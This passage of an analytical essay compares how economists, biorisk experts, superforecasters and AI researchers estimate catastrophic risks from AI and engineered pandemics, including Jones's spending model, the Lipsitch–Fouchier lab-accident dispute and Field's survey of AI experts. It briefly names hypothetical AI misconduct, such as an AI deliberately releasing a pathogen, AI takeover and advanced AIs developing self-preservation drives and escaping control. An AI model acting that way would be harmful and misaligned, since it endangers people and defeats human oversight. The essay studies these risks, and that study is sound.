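Economists have written about extinction more directly, but they usually take the probability from elsewhere. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) cites the survey of AI authors, with its median estimates of 5% or 10%, as a reason to take the danger seriously. He then sets the risk at 1% over about a decade, and calls the range he considers, 0% to 2%, relatively conservative. The 1% is a round number he chose to be well below the survey's medians, and he does not derive it from his economics.

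His model does show how to use a probability. A person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so she should spend nearly 2% of her income.

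The fuller version of the model assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to nothing if the risk is 0.1%.

Economists have collected evidence for only one of the three quantities in the equation, the value of life, by studying what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Nobody has data on how far spending would reduce the risk from AI. Jones handles the uncertainty by running ten million simulations with different values. When the risk could be anything from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the simulations it was zero. When the risk could be anything up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

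The next table shows how Jones's answer changes when other people's estimates replace his 1% and his other baseline values stay the same. The 2022 tournament's figures run to 2100, so the table uses ten years' worth, assuming that the risk is spread evenly. The AI authors' estimates weren't for the next ten years specifically, so their row assumes that the whole risk falls within that period.

| Source of the estimate | Risk over ten years | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
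|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.05% | 0% |
| Tournament AI experts | 0.4% | 5% |
| Jones's own baseline | 1% | 15.8% |
| Survey of AI authors | 5% | 33% |

The answer therefore ranges from nothing to a third of the economy, depending on whom one believes about AI. Jones's 1% is below the AI authors' median but about twenty times the superforecasters' figure.

Jones's 1% figure covers both AI takeover and some engineered pandemics, so a regulator couldn't use it for either one alone. In a later draft, he describes one form of the risk as a virus that people design with AI's help and that is deadlier and more contagious than smallpox.

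Leigh also borrows his estimates. He takes a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes about 10 percentage points to AI and 3 to engineered pandemics. He adds the survey of AI authors and a collection of estimates by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which run from zero to well above 10%. If a regulator counted Leigh, Jones and the AI authors as three sources who take the danger seriously, she would be counting the AI authors three times, because the economists add no independent evidence about the probability.

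Economists add a way to weigh the risk against the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. He considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and finds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if the AI also lengthens people's lives. Alignment researchers may reject that conclusion, but they can't work out the value of a longer life from their knowledge of AI systems.

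### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

Economists and scientists faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when nobody knew how much global warming would harm the world economy and the answer depended on both climate science and economics. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reports in-depth interviews with 19 experts from the social and natural sciences. Their estimates of the economic impact varied enormously, both overall and between disciplines. The gap was especially wide between mainstream economists and natural scientists, who expected much more damage.

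Economists knew how farms and firms adapt to change, while natural scientists knew more about how the climate might behave outside the range people have experienced. Economic estimates of climate damage have typically assumed that the climate will pass no tipping points before 2100, although climate scientists think it could pass several. Karger and colleagues' respondents made a similar assumption, that AI would affect the economy as earlier technologies had.

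Nordhaus interviewed so few people that the average depended heavily on how many he included from each discipline. Some economists responded by using the full range of damage estimates. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, included the outliers that others had cut off. They noted that earlier studies that allowed for such uncertainty had typically found larger emissions cuts worthwhile. A regulator who uses maxmin expected utility gets a similar result when she includes a group with high estimates.

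Economists who use a model instead of a survey still have to choose experts. Howard and Sylvan (2016) describe how the US government estimated the cost of carbon emissions with three models that four climate economists had developed. The economist Robert Pindyck objected that these models relied too much on their makers' opinions, and proposed using a simple average of experts' estimates instead. Howard and Sylvan suggested keeping the models but surveying experts to set the most uncertain values. A survey could likewise supply the risk and the effectiveness of spending in Jones's model, but someone would still have to decide whom to survey.

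A discipline's opinion can also change. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists to take a survey on climate change, and 738 responded. According to PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, they were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier, and they expected warming to slow global growth. But the institute's 2015 survey had a smaller and less international sample, so some of the change may come from who answered. The institute also invited only economists who had published on climate in leading journals, so the results don't show whether the rest of the profession had moved closer to natural scientists' views.

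## What virologists, epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists say about engineered pandemics

Far fewer specialists have put a number on the risk of an engineered pandemic than on the risk from AI. The organisers of the 2022 tournament counted only 14 of its participants as biorisk experts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* lists eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, two advisers and a professor among them, with some people in more than one role. Six worked on health security and the others on technology policy, disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering, with no one listed under virology.

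Outsiders cannot check how these experts reached their most important estimates. The organisers feared that written arguments about mass death from pathogens might help an attacker, so they kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament. Participants answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. All 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only seven completed the second, so its median for them is the fourth-highest answer.

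### How the gap grows with the size of the disaster

The table gives each group's median probabilities for events before 2100. The forecasts of a death toll above 1% of the population come from the main tournament, and the rest from the final survey.

| Event by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 3% | 0.8% |
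| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.63% |
| Other pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 0.85% | 1% |
| Other pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The experts gave a slightly lower probability than the superforecasters to a non-engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity. But for engineered pathogens, their median estimates were 2.6 times the superforecasters' for the smallest disaster, 3.75 times for a catastrophe and 100 times for extinction.

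Judging roughly by the medians, the experts expected about one in three engineered-pathogen catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. In the tournament's AI forecasts, the two groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. For pathogens, they disagreed mostly about what would happen after a tenth of humanity had died, a question that no single discipline covers.

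Discussion didn't bring the two groups' estimates closer. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the experts' estimate rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys, so experts dropping out didn't cause it.

The experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about the next few decades. In forecasts quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of people at 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25% and 1.5%. For 2050 to 2100, the experts added only 2.25 percentage points and the superforecasters 2.5. The paper converts the experts' forecasts into a yearly risk of 0.18% before 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% afterwards,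 so they apparently expected the higher risk to be temporary.

The tournament's teams could start from history when forecasting natural pandemics. Most used a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups' median forecasts were much lower, mainly because forecasters thought modern medicine had reduced the danger. Engineered pathogens have no comparable history, so the teams argued about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently lethal one and whether anyone who had it would manage to use it.

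### A forecast of no large attacks

The experts gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million people by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers. They expected 3.4 bioweapon attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 2. But their median forecast for attacks that killed more than 100,000 people was zero, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters forecast 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others.

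Some of the experts may have given the most likely number of attacks instead of the average they expected. Someone who thinks there is an 8% chance of one attack should give an average of 0.08, but might write zero. The superforecasters gave fractions, which suggests they were reporting averages. If the experts who wrote zero were giving the most likely number, they didn't contradict themselves, but their answers show only that they thought a large attack was less likely than not.

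Laboratory accidents could also kill millions. The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that each kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. For accidents alone to account for their 8% forecast, about one in six of those escapes would have to involve an engineered pathogen and kill 1% of humanity. Accidents also can't explain why the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, who expected slightly more escapes, 0.68.

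Williams suggests one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes. She also suggests the experts might have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, the experts' 1% estimate overlaps with estimates of AI takeover.

Much of the teams' written argument about attacks concerned motives. Many forecasters doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim when bullets and nuclear weapons were available. Others thought that a country without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill everyone.

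### How much AI would add to the risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used a larger and more qualified group and covered a smaller disaster. In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only.

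The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. Williams and colleagues then asked how that would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that the models could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Several other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists' answers were much like the experts'.

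The original 0.3% should already have included the chance that AI would reach that level. If that chance is p, and r is the risk if AI falls short, then

$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1-p) \times r$$

An expert who held both median views must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing the test in time. Most participants expected this only after 2030. In April 2025, Williams and colleagues and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists.

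Predicting when AI would pass a test is a question about machine learning, which most of the experts didn't study, and both they and the generalists got it wrong. Judging how much more dangerous the world would be afterwards draws on what biologists and biosecurity specialists know. A regulator could therefore discard the experts' forecast of AI progress and keep their 1.5% risk estimate.

An expert might disagree with this conclusion if she had assumed that any model able to match virologists on the test could also do much else. She would then take an early pass as a sign that the test was easier than she had thought. Later, most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026) slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a trial that gave laboratory novices help from AI.

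The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether laboratory biologists and biosecurity specialists gave different estimates. That difference would matter a lot to a regulator choosing between them. Separate figures wouldn't reveal much, though, because with 11 people in one group and 8 in the other, the averages would have to differ by about a standard deviation before a test could distinguish the difference from chance. People in the same field also disagree considerably. When 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers*, it found no consensus on how AI would affect their field.

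The specialists did agree that policy could help. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI added.

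Specialists in the two studies seem to have had quite different views of the danger. The 2025 experts' estimate of 0.3% a year, held constant from 2023 to 2050, adds up to about 8%. The tournament's experts gave the same probability to an engineered pathogen killing 1% of humanity by 2050, which would be 800 times as many deaths as in the epidemic the 2025 experts considered. At 1.5% a year, the total would be 34%, which leaves room for some epidemics to become far larger. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 experts were estimating a single year and their figure includes epidemics from unmodified pathogens.

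### Two estimates from one accident record

Specialists have been able to count laboratory accidents, unlike most other steps towards an engineered pandemic. But an epidemiologist and a virologist who started from the same records reached estimates that differ by a factor of about 40 million.

In 2014, the US government paused new funding for research that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more harmful or more transmissible between mammals. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They estimated the chance of a pandemic starting this way by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads around the world.

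American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, recorded 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens, a chance of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, an infection with a transmissible influenza virus had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading out of control. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% a year that one laboratory starts a pandemic.

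Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the death toll by assuming that 24% to 38% of 7 billion people would catch the virus and that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their assumptions give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million figure looks like a slip, because their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million much better.

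They acknowledged that the calculation might overstate the risk, because most laboratories doing this work had extra protection and a virus that spreads between animals might not spread between people. It might also understate the risk, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and some other countries had weaker standards.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that average infection rates across laboratories said little about the risk at his own. He lowered his estimate of that risk for each safety measure at Erasmus MC. For a laboratory with ten staff, he estimated that an infection would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

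### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The table shows each adjustment in Fouchier's calculation, using the upper end of both estimates. It also lists the objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts ten workers instead of an average laboratory | 3.4 | People with access may spend little time in the laboratory |
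| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | Removes bacterial infections but keeps the years of bacterial work |
| Better equipment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident record were already vaccinated |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already reflects prompt treatment |
| Infected staff release less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
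| Quarantine | 100 | There are no data, and someone has to notice the infection |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what might happen in people |

The first five adjustments make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make an infection 20,000 times less likely to spread, so the chance of spread accounts for more of the gap. Half of the adjustments are modest, and the two largest are hundredfold reductions. Without those two, Fouchier's estimate would be one escape in 3.3 million years. That is still about 4,000 times rarer than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, so the gap doesn't depend on any single assumption.

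Fouchier's choice to count only viruses rests on the fact that none of the recorded infections was viral. He took the true rate to be below one infection in the whole period. But if infections happen at a rate r per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

$$e^{-rn}$$

which is still 5% when rn equals 3. Seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is barely lower than the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. The true limit would be higher, because only some of those years involved viruses at biosafety level 3.

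The adjustments for spread have a different weakness, because several of them, including antiviral drugs and quarantine, fail together if no one notices that a worker has been exposed. If staff miss one infection in a hundred and a missed infection has a 60% chance of spreading, the chance of spread is at least 0.6%, however well the laboratory handles the other 99. That is 200 times Fouchier's upper figure of 0.003%.

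Infections might also begin outside the laboratory that made the virus, because even its best equipment can't protect people in another laboratory that receives dangerous material by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, in which staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated.

Fouchier's argument still has some merit. Sealed cabinets and vaccination probably reduce the risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should allow for a laboratory's extra safety measures. A regulator who accepted only his tenfold reduction for better facilities and an eightfold reduction in the amount of virus that infected staff release would expect about one pandemic per 67,000 laboratory-years.

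Fouchier also thought a death toll of hundreds of millions was unrealistic, because the 60% fatality rate came from confirmed human cases of bird flu, which leave out people who were never ill enough to see a doctor. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many missed cases. They also quoted Fouchier's earlier description of his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They wrote that if three-quarters of such viruses were harmless to people, the risk would fall only to a quarter of their estimate. The research would also become less useful, because health officials rely on it to identify which animal viruses threaten people.

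Neither side has seen a pandemic start in this way, so the dispute is about how each discipline estimates the risk of a rare event. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, as epidemiologists do with populations. Fouchier used his knowledge of one laboratory, which gave him good reason to think it was safer than average but didn't tell him how much safer. He chose several of the largest numbers himself. He later acknowledged, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis and that vaccines were not available for some of the viruses in such experiments.

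### What a regulator can do with such different estimates

Very low estimates are fragile in a way that higher ones aren't. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite work by Toby Ord and colleagues on this point. Someone who calculates a tiny probability has to consider the chance, q, that the calculation is wrong:

$$P = (1-q) \times P_{\text{model}} + q \times P_{\text{if wrong}}$$

Suppose a regulator is 99% confident in Fouchier's calculation and gives a 1% chance that the true risk is 0.1% a year. Her own estimate should then be about 0.001% a year, or one pandemic in 100,000 years. Almost all of that estimate comes from the 1% chance that he is wrong, so his figure could be ten times higher or lower without changing the result. His exact figure would matter only if she were almost certain that his model was right.

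The risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic also depends on how many laboratories do the work. Fouchier argued that a natural influenza pandemic, which has come about every 30 years, was orders of magnitude more likely than one from a laboratory. That holds for a single laboratory even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate of 0.1% a year. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories that in 2017 were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At 0.1% each, their combined risk would be 1.4% a year, compared with about 3.3% for a natural influenza pandemic.

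According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), none of the 11 infections that American laboratories reported from 2004 to 2010 killed anyone or spread to another person. This record is only slightly reassuring about a strain of influenza that passes easily between people, because none of the infections involved a virus.

The US National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research independently. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents across all such American research have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year of causing a global pandemic. This is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, which were for one laboratory. But even the low end is more than half a million times Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory, and the number of American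 laboratories is far too small to explain the difference. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for basic research on laboratory accidents.

### Deliberate misuse

These accident figures exclude the risk that someone steals a virus or recreates one from published research. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that scientists had previously used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm, and wanted this risk assessed too. Fouchier accepted that biosafety measures can't stop a malicious insider. He said his laboratory had security measures against this but that he couldn't describe them in detail, so outsiders have even less to check than they do with his accident figures.

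Gryphon judged misuse to be about as serious as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles the accident estimate, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. The doubling rests on a judgment about people's intentions, without data comparable to the 2,044 laboratory-years behind the accident estimate.

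Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed bioweapons experts for *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They reasoned that weighing the security risks of biological research requires judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse, and they considered both judgments very uncertain. A regulator who wants one figure for the danger from this research has to combine such opinions with a rate based on counted infections.

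## Whether the groups differ because of knowledge, selection or interest

When specialists on a danger give much higher estimates than other people, they may know something the others don't. People who already feared the danger may also have been more likely to become specialists, and some specialists gain if others share their fear. Williams's medians for extinction from engineered pathogens, 1% for biorisk experts and 0.01% for superforecasters, fit any of these explanations.

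Why the groups' estimates differ matters to a regulator who is deciding whom to admit as an expert. If the experts know more, she should move towards their estimate even if there are only a few of them. If selection produced the difference, the number of experts who agree matters little, and she needs to find out what convinced them. If interest produced it, she should discount estimates that benefit the people who give them.

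### Field's survey of AI experts

The most direct evidence on knowledge comes from a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study.

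About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. These percentages match a total of 86 people rather than 111, probably because only 87 reached the last part of the survey. That would mean there were eight safety researchers, but their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the scores seem to come from seven people.

Field asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

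| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek things such as self-preservation whatever their main goal | 63% |
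| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling many variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |

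Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The average rating for the statement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, either as a tool that its users can control or as an agent that might escape control.

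Respondents who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

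Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is fairly weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity explains about 5% of the variation in opinion, and the 15% who thought we could always turn off AIs were about four of 26 people. The safety researchers alone could account for much of the pattern, because they knew the terms well and rated the claim that risks are overstated almost 1.5 standard deviations below the academics' average.

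Respondents could also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the meaning of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew that term. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

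### Whether learning raises concern or concern leads to learning

A survey that asks everyone once can't show whether people became concerned by studying AI safety or studied it because they were concerned. For example, a survey of 200 researchers might find that 60% of the 100 who took a course on AI safety are worried, compared with 40% of the 100 who didn't. The course could have caused this difference if chance decided who enrolled, 40% of each group was worried beforehand, and the course raised that share to 60% among its students. But the survey would find the same result if 100 of the researchers were worried beforehand, 60 of them enrolled along with 40 unworried researchers, and the course changed nobody's mind.

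Field also ran an experiment that could have separated these explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four passages, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the alignment problem. Another, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a dramatic near future. The third was Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, and the control was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction.

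Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Russell's was the best received. Only about 22 people read each passage, for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It shows that a short text seldom changes an expert's mind, but it didn't test the effect of longer study, such as a year.

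### The selection argument

The case for discounting agreement among specialists runs as follows:

1. People seldom choose to work on alignment or engineered pandemics unless they think the risk is high.
2. People who look into the arguments and find them weak go and work on something else, so surveys of specialists miss them.
3. The field will therefore consist mostly of people with high estimates, whether the risk is high or low.
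4. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
5. So agreement among the specialists is weak evidence that the risk is high.

Bayes' rule shows how weak. Let H be the claim that the risk is high, and R the event that the group reports a high risk. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

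Suppose a regulator starts by giving H a 20% chance. The table shows what she should believe after hearing from three invented groups.

| Group | Reports high risk if H is true | Reports high risk if H is false | Her probability after a high report | Her probability after a low report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Partial selection | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Complete selection | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

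A report of high risk is no evidence if the group would have made it whether or not it was true. Partly selecting a group for worry makes its report of high risk weaker evidence, but still some evidence. It also makes a report of low risk more persuasive, because worried people would rarely report low risk by mistake.

Real fields probably select their members partly by how alarmed they are. Suppose 10,000 people look into a danger, and 60% come away alarmed if the risk is high, but only 20% if it is low. One in ten of the alarmed people then takes a job in the field, and one in 200 of the others. If the risk is high, the field has 620 members, 97% of whom are alarmed. If it is low, the field has 240 members, 83% of whom are alarmed, so a poll of the field would find a large alarmed majority in both cases. A poll of all 10,000 would easily distinguish the two cases, but it would have to include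 the people who read the arguments and lost interest.

People may specialize in AI takeover risk because the arguments are good. Most researchers who study the effects of smoking think it is dangerous, and that is no reason to distrust them. But outsiders can check the death rates from smoking, and nobody can do that for AI takeover, so a regulator needs some other way to tell whether the specialists formed their opinions before or after they examined the evidence.

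*Ingroup deference* proposes a way for members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, to decide when to trust one another's unusual beliefs. Others should move towards a group's opinions if the group started with ordinary ones and changed them because of something it learned, and away from them if they were unusual from the beginning.

The essay illustrates this with a population in which half of the people initially give an event a probability of 1/3 and the other half give it 1/2. A researcher who investigates has a 10% chance of finding a reason to raise her probability by 1/6, a 10% chance of finding a reason to lower it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of learning nothing useful. She then reports 1/2. Someone who doesn't know where she started should think it eight times as likely that she began at 1/2 and learned nothing as that she began at 1/3 and learned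 something. He should therefore raise his own probability by only 1/54, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows that she began at 1/3 should raise his by the full 1/6, or about 17 points.

By this reasoning, a regulator should give more weight to an alignment researcher who used to think the danger was far-fetched than to one who has feared AI since adolescence. The regulator can check what each researcher wrote at the time, since people may misremember their earlier opinions. Former sceptics are a selected group too, because those who stayed sceptical didn't become alignment researchers.

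The essay also rejects the common view that outsiders can be ignored if they haven't engaged with the arguments. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky and has spent far less time on the question. Yudkowsky's decades of thought are evidence of danger, but Zuckerberg's continued disbelief is also evidence against it, because he could have deferred to Yudkowsky and didn't. The essay compares this to Sikh scholars, who probably know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone else but should still learn something from the many people who find it too implausible to study. Some of Field's respondents may likewise have avoided the safety literature because they had heard enough to doubt it.

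### How the surveys recruited their experts

Many effective altruists consider AI and engineered pandemics among the world's most serious problems. About 42% of the 2022 tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These figures cover all 80 experts, including those on nuclear war and climate change, and attending a meetup doesn't mean someone holds a particular belief. But people who read the same essays and know one another don't form their views entirely independently. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%), so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

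Surveys of specialists on engineered pandemics have similar problems. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reviews three of them and finds only one well designed. The other two are the tournament and a 2025 study of AI and biorisk by Williams and colleagues. That study invited about 1,500 experts but received only 46 completed surveys, perhaps because the organisers told people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work.

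In the survey that the review prefers, published in 2026, Sabra and colleagues approached 25 highly experienced biosecurity experts, and 13 took part. The participants were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones, whereas the tournament's experts thought engineered pathogens were the greater danger at every size of disaster. The survey is too small to settle the matter, and its participants rated their concern rather than estimating probabilities. Still, the difference suggests that recruitment affected the tournament's answers but wasn't the only source of concern about engineered pathogens.

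### Thorstad's criticism of the authorities on biorisk

Authors also select experts when they decide whom to cite. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023) that effective altruists often rely on the wrong people. He writes that many of their standard texts come from young authors who lack advanced degrees in their fields and have published little academic work. Much of this writing appears on blogs and forums, where no independent reviewer can reject it. He also thinks that readers defer too much to a few celebrities, including Yudkowsky, who he says has a record of bombastic and inaccurate predictions.

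Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) examines Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord supports the estimate with the history of laboratory escapes, the Soviet bioweapons programme, the spread of cheap biotechnology, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to make anthrax weapons. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but says none shows that anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation. For example, Ord reports that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists but omits a leading expert's conclusion that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad concludes that Ord has contradicted a sceptical expert consensus without giving enough reason.

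Readers questioned whether this consensus exists. One counted the experts cited in an earlier part of the series and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Another objected that Thorstad had reported that the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens during the tournament, but not that the biorisk experts raised theirs. The biorisk experts' estimate of 1% is about a third of Ord's. Thorstad's supporters can answer that the tournament recruited many of those experts because they worked on existential risk. So each side can dismiss the other's experts as a biased selection.

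Readers also objected that past failures are weak evidence of what amateurs or governments could do with the biology of 2085. One defender of Thorstad replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that Ord's figure still looks like a guess. Ord and Thorstad are both philosophers, so their credentials don't settle the dispute. A regulator who insisted on training in biology would have to disregard both and consult the specialists they cite.

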